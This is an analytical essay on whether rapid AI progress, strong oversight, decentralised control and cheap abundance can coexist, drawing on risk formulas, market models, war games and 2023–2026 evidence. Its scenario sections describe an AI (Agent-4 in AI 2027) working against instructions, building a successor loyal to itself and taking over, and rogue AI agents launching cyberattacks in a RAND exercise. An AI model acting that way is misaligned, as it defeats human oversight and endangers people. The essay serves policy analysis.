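Differences among holders raise the risk further. If 999 holders would never misuse the model and one certainly would, the average probability of misuse per holder is still 0.001, but misuse is certain. The average is also likely to rise as access widens, because the first ten holders may be large companies with lawyers and security teams, while a model anyone can download will also reach criminals.

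The risk of misuse grows with time as well as with the number of holders. If p is a yearly probability, ten holders have a 10% chance of at least one misuse within ten years and a 63% chance within a hundred. Concentrating control therefore delays misuse but doesn't prevent it, unless the holders become more trustworthy or defences improve.

Having more holders can sometimes make each one more careful. Sebastian Mallaby makes this point about nuclear weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. The only country to drop atom bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them, and Mallaby thinks a somewhat stronger China might similarly stabilise the AI rivalry between the superpowers. The formula doesn't capture this because it keeps p the same however many holders there are. But the argument depends on holders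 being able to identify an attacker and strike back. Mallaby doesn't extend it to criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and he regards the spread of powerful open-weight models to them as an urgent problem.

One of several replies from advocates of openness is that outside scrutiny of open-weight models could lower p. The last column of the table shows how much lower it would have to be. Going from ten holders to 1,000 requires a hundredfold reduction to keep the overall risk at 1%. Scrutiny could plausibly achieve that for accidents, since developers can fix a flaw once somebody reports it, but it would do much less to stop a holder who wants to cause harm and can remove the safeguards.

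Gan makes a less familiar argument for openness. If all labs published their capability findings immediately and worked from one shared frontier, no lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also add to a danger affecting the whole frontier, so each would have to take all of that danger into account. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Gan presents this as a benchmark, not a forecast, because real releases come late, labs keep some research private and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in the model is also loss of control over AI, whereas the main worry about open models is deliberate misuse.

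Even if some holders attempt misuse, defensive technology is meant to make their attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^N. With 1,000 holders and p = 0.001, defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 bring the chance of a successful attack down to 1%. This is the hope behind the d/acc scenario. Better defences work against everyone's models, including copies that no inspector can find. But they have to exist in every field that attackers might choose, because stopping 99% of computer intrusions doesn't protect anyone from an engineered virus.

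A third approach is to verify how people use the computer chips that train AI. Tamper-resistant chips could keep records that let an inspector confirm the size of a training run, ideally without revealing the developer's data or methods. Mallaby notes that powerful models need huge clusters of chips, which are visible and can be regulated even though software crosses borders easily. Such checks could in principle extend oversight to many developers in many countries, which addresses the problem of too few inspectors.

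Chip verification works before a model exists or during its large-scale use, but does little once the finished model is on private computers. It is therefore much better at reconciling strong oversight with many builders than with unlimited copies. Either many builders or unlimited copies would satisfy the four-goal definition of decentralised control, under which many organisations can build, run or alter models.

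### Cheap abundance and decentralised control

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but answering one more question with it costs little, so a producer's average cost falls as it serves more customers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expect strong competition among models behind the frontier.

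An invented market shows how this affects prices. Each unit of AI service costs $1 to supply, and the price in dollars is 10 minus the number of units sold, in billions. Every firm pays the same fixed cost for training and decides how much to supply given what the others supply.

| Training cost per firm | Firms that can break even | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 | $2.00 |
| $5 billion | 3 | $3.25 |
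| $9 billion | 2 | $4.00 |
| $20 billion | 1 | $5.50 |

In this market, prices are lower when there are many producers, and expensive training threatens both low prices and the number of producers. Eight firms charge less than a single firm would, even though each pays for its own training. The claim that scale makes AI cheap is therefore incomplete, because a producer with low costs still needs a reason to charge low prices.

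Low prices and decentralised control conflict again if someone can regulate the price. When training costs $5 billion, a single firm required to charge just enough to cover its costs would set a price of about $1.60, roughly half of what three competing firms charge. The cheapest arrangement is therefore one closely regulated producer. People who trust regulators to hold prices down have to choose between the lowest price and decentralised control, while those who don't have good reason to prefer competition for both price and decentralisation.

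A growing market can support more producers if training costs stay the same. In the example, a market four times as large could support seven firms that each spend $5 billion on training. But if training costs also quadruple, the market can again support only three. Whether the frontier becomes more or less concentrated therefore depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than training costs.

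*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms made up mostly of machines, whose output grows roughly as the number of machines raised to a power. Doubling the machines increases output by a factor of about 1.87 if the power is 0.9, and about 2.14 if it is 1.1. If the power is below 1, firms with reasonable costs stay limited in size however large the market becomes. If it is above 1, nearly all output ends up in a single firm as the market grows. A small change in how well large groups of AI systems work together could therefore determine whether thousands of firms survive or only one.

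The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI concentrates market power. *AI and the Economy* (2026) observes that AI lowers the barriers to starting a business but also gives dominant firms economies of scale and a first-mover advantage. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, how concentrated the market appears depends heavily on how the market is defined, and the structure of the supply chain determines where market power can arise. Anyone proposing a composite with decentralised control should specify which layer of the industry they mean, because many competing model developers who all rent computers from the same few companies are less independent than they look.

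Low prices don't determine who becomes rich, either. In the invented market, three firms with training costs of $5 billion each barely break even, while a monopolist with the same costs makes a profit of about $15 billion. If the law capped the monopolist's price, customers would keep most of that money, but the firm would still control the technology. Shared ownership, like the funds that pay dividends in the Tool AI scenario, spreads the profits without spreading the ability to build AI. That may satisfy people who want decentralised control because they fear concentrated wealth, but it wouldn't satisfy those who fear concentrated power.

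### Trilemmas

Several writers claim that three goals conflict as a group. The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, describes a trilemma of progress, participation and safety, in which each camp gives up one goal:

| Path | Gives up | Puts first | Keeps at a basic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Progress | Participation |
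| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Safety | Progress |
| Shared stagnation | Progress | Participation | Safety |

Each of these paths fully achieves one goal and keeps only a basic version of another, which is worse than the usual trilemma, where two of the three goals are achievable. But the Project doesn't regard the trilemma as unavoidable. It blames the three failures on camps that assume they must accept large trade-offs, and proposes a fourth path that combines all three goals.

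The Project's case rests on better ways of making decisions together. Taiwan, for example, used the online tool Pol.is to find statements that people with opposing views agreed on, and these became the basis for complex legislation. The Project also wants companies with capped returns, so that investors have less reason to put profit ahead of safety. It proposes experiments with citizens' assemblies on how companies should release AI models. If such methods were fast and accurate, the public could take part without slowing progress or ignoring danger.

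These examples support the weaker claim that participation can require smaller trade-offs than people think. They don't show that all three goals can be met together at the frontier, and the Project acknowledges that there is too little data to tell how well many promising mechanisms work in different settings. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes partnerships with leading AI labs and governments, but also says the infrastructure is still under construction.

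Participation is also different from decentralised control. A single government laboratory could involve the public deeply by following the decisions of a citizens' assembly, while nobody else could build AI. This arrangement avoids the problem of many holders, so a solution to the Project's trilemma could leave the conflict between oversight and decentralised control unresolved.

Sebastian Elbaum and Mallaby, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, published the essay "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. According to Mallaby's summary in the podcast, American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these goals conflict in certain respects. Dan Kurtz-Phelan, who interviewed Mallaby, divides the goals differently, treating leading China as part of the case for innovation and preventing a national security catastrophe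 as a separate goal.

The change of wording affects the conflict because calming the public might take only visible reassurance, whereas preventing a catastrophe takes effective oversight. Mallaby favours a federal authority that must test frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and can block dangerous ones. That would serve both aims, though with some loss of speed.

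Mallaby also loosens the trilemma by changing what it means to be ahead. Mallaby argues that a country doesn't win by getting the best model first, because organisations need time to adopt AI and countries need data centres and electricity to run it. A country could then accept slower progress at the frontier without losing the race to put AI to use. Mallaby would slightly relax American restrictions on selling chips to China in exchange for a joint agreement that reduces the danger from rogue actors. Anyone who believes that the first lab to automate AI research will pull permanently ahead has to reject this solution, so the disagreement depends on how quickly AI can improve itself and how much slow adoption matters.

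Other writers choose different goals. Mathias Risse of Harvard University chooses technological power, governance and a commitment to rights, and argues that China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) presents democratic accountability as conflicting with public control of infrastructure and economic competitiveness.

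Three cases are very little evidence for an impossibility, because this pattern would be unsurprising even if nothing prevented the combination. If each jurisdiction had an independent 50% chance of meeting each condition, the chance that none of the three would meet all three conditions would be (7/8)³, or about 67%.

The best-known trilemma in economics has firmer support. A country can't fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates at the same time, because investors would move their money to wherever it earned more and break the fixed rate. Each AI trilemma needs an equally specific account of what would go wrong. The closest example among the AI goals is the problem of inspecting many fast-moving developers. This problem depends on how many developers an inspector can check, and a matrix that compares goals in pairs can miss it.

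### Four ways to remove a conflict

Two goals that conflict today may be compatible if they are pursued one after the other. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this by racing until they reach the safety threshold and then advancing only as fast as safety does. The first months of a delay may also reduce risk more than later ones. In Gan's model, the first 12 months of delay under a common rule lower the risk of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, or more than 2 points a month, while the next 39 months lower it by 41, or about 1 point a month. Timing can also help with open models if developers withhold the weights until defenders have had time to prepare. But somebody has to enforce the order, and a company that gains a decisive lead during the first stage may have no reason to start the second.

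Strong oversight could apply to the most dangerous models while everyone remains free to use and alter the rest. Suppose ten organisations hold a frontier model and each has a 0.001 probability of misusing it, while 1,000 others hold a weaker model and each has a 0.00001 probability of misusing it. The chance of any misuse is about 2%, compared with 64% if the others also had the frontier model. This approach also makes economic sense if competition is strongest behind the frontier. However, weaker models improve quickly. Mallaby puts Chinese developers, who often release open weights, about eight months behind American ones. A dangerous ability could therefore reach unrestricted models within a year, unless the rules depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against the newest ones.

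**Weakening one state** can resolve a conflict. For example, a dozen developers might be enough instead of 1,000. With a misuse probability of p = 0.001 per holder, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1.2% for twelve holders and 63% for 1,000. Someone who wants rapid progress might accept a takeoff of six years instead of one and a half. This is often the solution that gives up the least, since many conflicts occur only between extremes, but it works only for people who still want the weakened version. People who value open models because nobody can take them away will not see twelve licensed companies as a compromise.

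Adding a new mechanism can change what people gain from their choices. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to study a clause by which developers promise to share extremely large profits. Sharing makes a rival's victory less painful, so it lowers e. With five teams, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. This reduction depends on losers believing that the winner will pay.

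Enforcement can replace some of that belief. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact could rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. Chip verification could support such a pact by letting each side check that the other had stopped. But a mechanism that lets oversight coexist with many developers can also concentrate power in the people who run it, because they could switch off chips around the world.

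## Role-play exercises and branching stories

In a role-play exercise, people play firms and governments and react to one another's moves. They sometimes do things that no modeller would have listed, whereas a formal model fixes each player's options in advance. Role-play can therefore test whether a combination is reachable, given what everyone involved would want to do along the way. A consistency matrix doesn't test this. All four goals might be compatible once they are in place but still be unreachable, because somebody would gain by ceasing to cooperate partway.

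Suppose that strong oversight depends on an agreement among four actors lasting five rounds, and that each actor has a 5% chance of breaking it in any round. The agreement survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with about 60% if there are only two actors. Nobody knows the real chances, which depend on what each actor believes about the others, but players under pressure are good at finding moments when breaking an agreement looks attractive.

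### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running game of this kind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed, and the team finds in-person games more instructive than the online version.

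The games show what happens to safety and cooperation when AI advances quickly. Racing destabilised the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were not always robust. Because the rules build in fast progress, the games can't show whether players would have chosen a slower pace from the start.

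Gruetzemacher and colleagues use phrases such as "few games" instead of publishing a tally of outcomes, so readers cannot tell how often players combined fast progress with safety and cooperation. They do report that no team in the 43 games delayed deploying its AI for the sake of safety. If such a delay had the same chance of happening in every game, that chance is probably below 7%, since at 7% there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no delays in 43 games.

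That estimate applies only to games with these rules and similar players. Unlike a team in a game, a real company that deploys too early could lose its customers or face prosecution. But real executives also have far more money at stake if they fall behind. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

### Starting from April 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also runs a tabletop exercise in which players talk through a scenario and decide what their characters do. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, in four-hour sessions with 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

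The exercise begins in April 2027 in the group's story. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. It expects governments to consider extreme measures after that.

Most sessions end with superintelligence. In some, governments pay too little attention and the leading company gains power over them. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The group gives no percentages for these outcomes.

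These endings suggest that a late start leaves little room for a composite future. By April 2027, security has failed, two rival countries have the same model, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. Inspectors would have only months to build what normally takes years. The games provide much less evidence about a world that begins to prepare earlier. They also aren't independent support for *AI 2027*, which drew on more than a dozen such exercises.

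### Crises in Washington

RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a shorter format. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council, advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis changes once, usually for the worse. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations, and Rich Girven of RAND says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

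Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had achieved AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down Chinese work. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

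Much of the disagreement depended on whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who thought so favoured aggressive responses that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Rapid growth can undermine oversight in this way, because officials who believe in a decisive lead have a reason to drop the checks that slow them down, even if they support those checks in general.

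The Robot Insurgency scenario exposed a conflict between two policies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began with a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched it and were spreading around the world.

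If China had attacked, players wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to shut down networks. They judged that they couldn't do both. A wrong guess about the attacker in the first week of this crisis could rule out the cooperation needed in the second week, even though a table might well show "deter China" and "cooperate with China" as compatible over a decade.

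Players also found gaps in their own plans. They wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, but doubted that the government knew which machines were in use or could coordinate quickly with the companies that made them. Some suggested physical switches inside the machines, and two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises on biological threats, where proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and watching for outbreaks. Combining strong oversight with decentralised control would require systems like these to be in place before the capabilities spread.

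The mix of players varied a great deal between the four Robot Insurgency sessions.

| Session | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in one session. All four groups wanted better ways to identify attackers, which suggests that this finding doesn't depend on the players' backgrounds, but it may reflect the scenario, because the facilitators gave every group a crisis in which the attacker was unidentified. A rogue AI appeared in all four sessions because RAND's researchers wrote it into the scenario, so its appearance is not evidence that one is likely.

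### Thirty people in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out three descriptors that form 30 combinations: five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI systems, and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one).

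Like the Centre for Future Generations, the organisers chose scenarios partly for relevance, picking five that highlighted neglected security risks. They thought superintelligence that people can control was highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Small groups then discussed what each world of 2030 would be like. Nobody played through the years before 2030, so the workshop tested the worlds themselves more than how they might come about.

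Two of the five come fairly close to the wish list. In AI Stall, progress nearly stops, developers in most countries catch up, and competition makes good AI affordable to anyone with a phone, but criminals still cause serious harm because defenders adopt AI too slowly. In Precarious Precipice, progress stays fast, advanced models spread to most countries and AI lowers living costs, but the world is one breakthrough away from systems that may be impossible to control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that governments could impose a limit just short of that breakthrough. They expect the resulting world to be prosperous and much less precarious, though hard to maintain. It would meet three of the goals but give up further rapid growth.

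Participants discussing a single American-controlled superintelligence identified several ways countries might be tempted to deviate from that scenario. Rivals might launch a nuclear strike before the gap in power grew too wide. The leading country might pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and keep using it in secret. Ordinary people might also benefit little, because the owner would need so much energy and computing power to fend off attacks. So concentrating control doesn't guarantee cheap abundance, even when the technology could provide it.

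When the single controller was China, participants identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Some explained that the United States was Canada's ally. A workshop in Beijing would presumably have reached different judgments about American and Chinese control. Participants from one alliance can say a lot about what their own governments would fear, but their views on which concentrated future is tolerable partly reflect their country's alliances.

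### Two endings for AI 2027

In a written scenario, the same few people choose everybody's moves, but *AI 2027* does have one real branching point. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against its instructions. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes six to four to keep using the model in the "race" ending, and six to four to hold back in the "slowdown" ending.

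| Goal | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Kept: superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 | Kept: superintelligence arrives in 2028, after a delay of some months |
| Strong oversight | Lost: Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself | Partly kept: researchers shut down Agent-4 and build models they can understand, but a small committee controls the result |
| Decentralised control | Lost: a few projects lead, and the AI then takes over | Lost: OpenBrain absorbs its rivals' computing power |
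| Cheap abundance | Brief: robots create great wealth until the AI kills humanity in 2030 | Kept: cures, cheap goods and a basic income |

In the slowdown ending, the US government makes trailing companies hand over most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from about 20% to 50%. The larger lead gives the company time to work on safety without falling behind China, as in the race models, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the oversight committee includes OpenBrain's own leaders, so it is not independent of the developer. As a result, the better ending achieves only two of the four goals.

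The AI Futures Project has since changed some of its assumptions. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the writers' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the idea of one dominant American company and puts two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, because several firms were close together at the start of 2026. It also departs from the slowdown ending's account of how OpenBrain discovers and shuts down a misaligned Agent-4.

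A closer race is more decentralised, but it removes the lead that made the slowdown possible. If rivals are only a month behind, a company that pauses for three months falls behind them unless they pause too. Caution then requires an agreement or a government order.

In October 2025 the same group announced a story about what governments *should* do. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world, and that the attempt can reveal which parts need fixing. *AI 2040* followed in 2026 and gives up speed for restraint and a wider frontier.

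The hard step in *AI 2040* is getting the American and Chinese governments to act together. Many of RAND's players hesitated at a similar point, and most of the AI Futures Project's own games end with superintelligence instead of a long delay. Both sets of games begin in the middle of a crisis, so they don't refute the scenario, but they show that this step needs the most support, such as reliable ways to check that the other side has stopped.

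### Referees, roles and repeated games

The game master has to decide what happens after each move, often in seconds. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had played in an AI Futures game, wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies and wasn't limited by the game master's time for rulings. If the game master believes that inspections of AI developers rarely work, an inspection agreement will tend to fail in that game. Swapping game masters between sessions would show how much their beliefs affect the outcome. The AI Futures Project invites challenges in another way, by offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

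RAND asks players to represent the interests of their assigned office without being bound by them, so a player's choice may reflect either the office's interests or the player's own views. Players may also take risks out of curiosity because they know they are in a game. A move that several groups discover independently is therefore more informative than the share of games that end well. It shows that the temptation exists, while the share depends on the rules, the referee and who was invited to play.

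Software could run many more games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform on which language models play open-ended war games, including fully automated ones that analysts can repeat many times. Repetition would reduce the effect of chance, but players based on one model would share its blind spots, as in the simulated expert panels discussed earlier.

A more direct test for the four goals would be to start the players inside the composite, with rapid progress, strong inspectors, many developers and cheap AI already in place, and record who breaks it first and why. Rerunning the game with that weakness fixed, for instance with better inspection tools, would show whether the composite lasts longer or fails somewhere else.

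## The record of deployed AI, 2023 to 2026

Players in an exercise can try out combinations that don't exist yet, while the experience of companies and governments with deployed AI shows which of the four goals people have already met at the same time. If two goals have been met together, they can coexist, even if raters had rejected the pair. The absence of a pair is weaker evidence, because the goals may be incompatible or nobody may have tried to combine them.

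Many of the best figures come from software and computer security, where testers can score results automatically. These figures are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving in medicine or teaching.

### Longer tasks and a hardened network

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the research organisation measures the pace of AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

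GO-Science cites METR's time horizons for the best models, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports slower growth over a longer period, with horizons doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The essay also revisits a personal forecast of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, made before Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

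The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate because METR has few very long tasks, and the human times for them are more often guesses. Shorter horizons are also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

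In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its data and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When Metavert read the data in October, the May update was still the last one logged. So the current tasks can't show whether the 24-hour forecast was too low.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures pace differently, using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how quickly models have worked through them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The institute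 then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results the institute published on 1 December.

| OpenAI model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
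| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The head start alone can't explain the difference between April and December, and another tester saw a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the four-goal example, rapid progress means that the range of tasks widens greatly from year to year, and in computer security it did so in eight months.

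### Cheaper because faster

The median cost of breaking into the same network fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The whole saving came from the newer model needing about a third of the time. Median cost divided by median time was about $10 an hour for the older model and $11 for the newer one.

This evidence is useful because it shows a mechanism. Any two trends that have moved steadily since 2023 will look related whether or not they are. Here, though, a model's greater capability let it do a fixed job for less money. That supports the assumption in the illustrative cross-impact matrix that rapid progress promotes cheap goods.

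Rapid progress and low prices have also coincided for ordinary users. GO-Science reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, while revenues at leading developers multiplied. Prices were evidently low enough for hundreds of millions of people, but 800 million is about a tenth of the world's population, well short of "nearly everyone".

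User numbers also measure access to a service, whereas the fourth goal covers the goods that AI makes possible, such as new medicines. There is little to measure yet for those goods. GO-Science expects a large share of the gains to go to frontier firms, their investors and the owners of key inputs. That could happen even if chatbots are cheap, and new medicines could still be expensive.

### A concentrated frontier and a commodity behind it

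Control of AI can be concentrated at the frontier and decentralised behind it at the same time. GO-Science finds that a few large technology companies already dominate frontier AI development and expects this to continue or increase towards 2030. It also expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become commodities, with widely available models built into more and more products.

The two tiers have different economics. Few newcomers can match the capital spending of the largest technology firms, which more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. GO-Science says that China has since become the leader in open-weight systems.

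METR's update log gives a rough picture of which developers had models worth measuring. In 2025 METR added models from six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Between January and May 2026 it added models only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. This is weak evidence that fewer developers were at the frontier, because METR says that it lacks the capacity for complete coverage and gives priority to models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI. In May it listed xAI's Grok 4.3 among the recent models it hadn't yet measured.

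How far the open tier trails depends on pace as well as on the calendar. Sebastian Mallaby's estimate, that Chinese developers are about eight months behind American ones, is a measure of time. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every D months, a follower who is L months behind can do tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If a model trails the leader by eight months and time horizons double every seven months, the leader's horizon is 2.2 times as long. If horizons double every three months, it is 6.3 times as long. A constant lag therefore becomes a wider gap in ability when progress speeds up. METR's figures are consistent with this. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 12 hours that the best model reached six months later.

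This affects how to score the composite future. The four-goal example calls control decentralised if many organisations in many countries can build, run or alter models *near* the frontier. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether rapid growth and decentralised control have already occurred together. Someone who counts eight months behind as near will say they have, while someone who looks at what the models can do will say they haven't, because the followers are at a sixth of the leaders' level.

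Decentralised control and low prices are easier to combine. The widely available tier is also the cheap one, plausibly because many suppliers compete. Low prices don't require many suppliers, though, since the cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell between two models from the same company.

### Cheap open models and ordinary defences

Raters doubt that decentralised control and strong oversight can coexist more often than they doubt any other pair, mainly because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the people who misuse it. Some direct evidence came in November 2026, when the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) summarises it in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

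Since September, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers take software frameworks that security professionals wrote to test their own defences and combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

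The NCSC also gives reasons for calm. It says that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capabilities. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. Good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen.

Preventable attacks can still do a great deal of harm, because agents let an attacker try many more targets. Suppose 2% of 10,000 organisations have left a password or key exposed. A human team that can examine 50 organisations would find about one exposed organisation, while an agent that examines all 10,000 would find about 200. The agent needs no new techniques, and each of the 200 could have prevented its breach.

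The NCSC's reassurance concerns defence, not oversight. In the four-goal example, strong oversight means that independent bodies can inspect powerful systems and stop dangerous uses. Here the inspectors could watch the attacks and advise the victims, but they couldn't stop anyone from running an open model. Only resellers can be controlled in that way, because a company can close an account that it finds reselling access. So decentralised control and strong oversight have not occurred together in the strict sense. Instead, decentralised control has occurred with defences that work where people use them, which resembles the d/acc future more than the supervised one. Many people who want oversight would accept that if it prevented the same harm.

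The Zero Energy results make it doubtful that the reassurance will last. The NCSC reviewed the network's design, which follows many recommended security practices, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time. The institute ran its tests with safeguards off, so they show little about what a member of the public could do with OpenAI's service. They better indicate what people could do with an open-weight model of the same ability, since users can remove its safeguards.

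If open models reach this level eight months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, they will do so in the summer of 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because Mallaby's lag may not hold for hacking and real networks have people watching them. With the same lag, open models in December 2026 would be about as capable as the best closed model was in April, when it first beat a small and weakly defended network. That fits the kind of attack the NCSC describes, though one match could be a coincidence.

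Defenders have the same technology. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation of such flaws. This is compatible with the later warning, because the attackers were using old weaknesses that organisations had left open.

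David Chismon, one of the NCSC post's three authors, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The four-goal matrix scored cheap goods as having no influence on oversight. The NCSC's account suggests that score should be negative while attackers lead, and the patching figures suggest it could later become positive.

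### Tested releases

Rapid growth and oversight have partly coexisted in frontier AI. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against its own risk thresholds and couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only "High".

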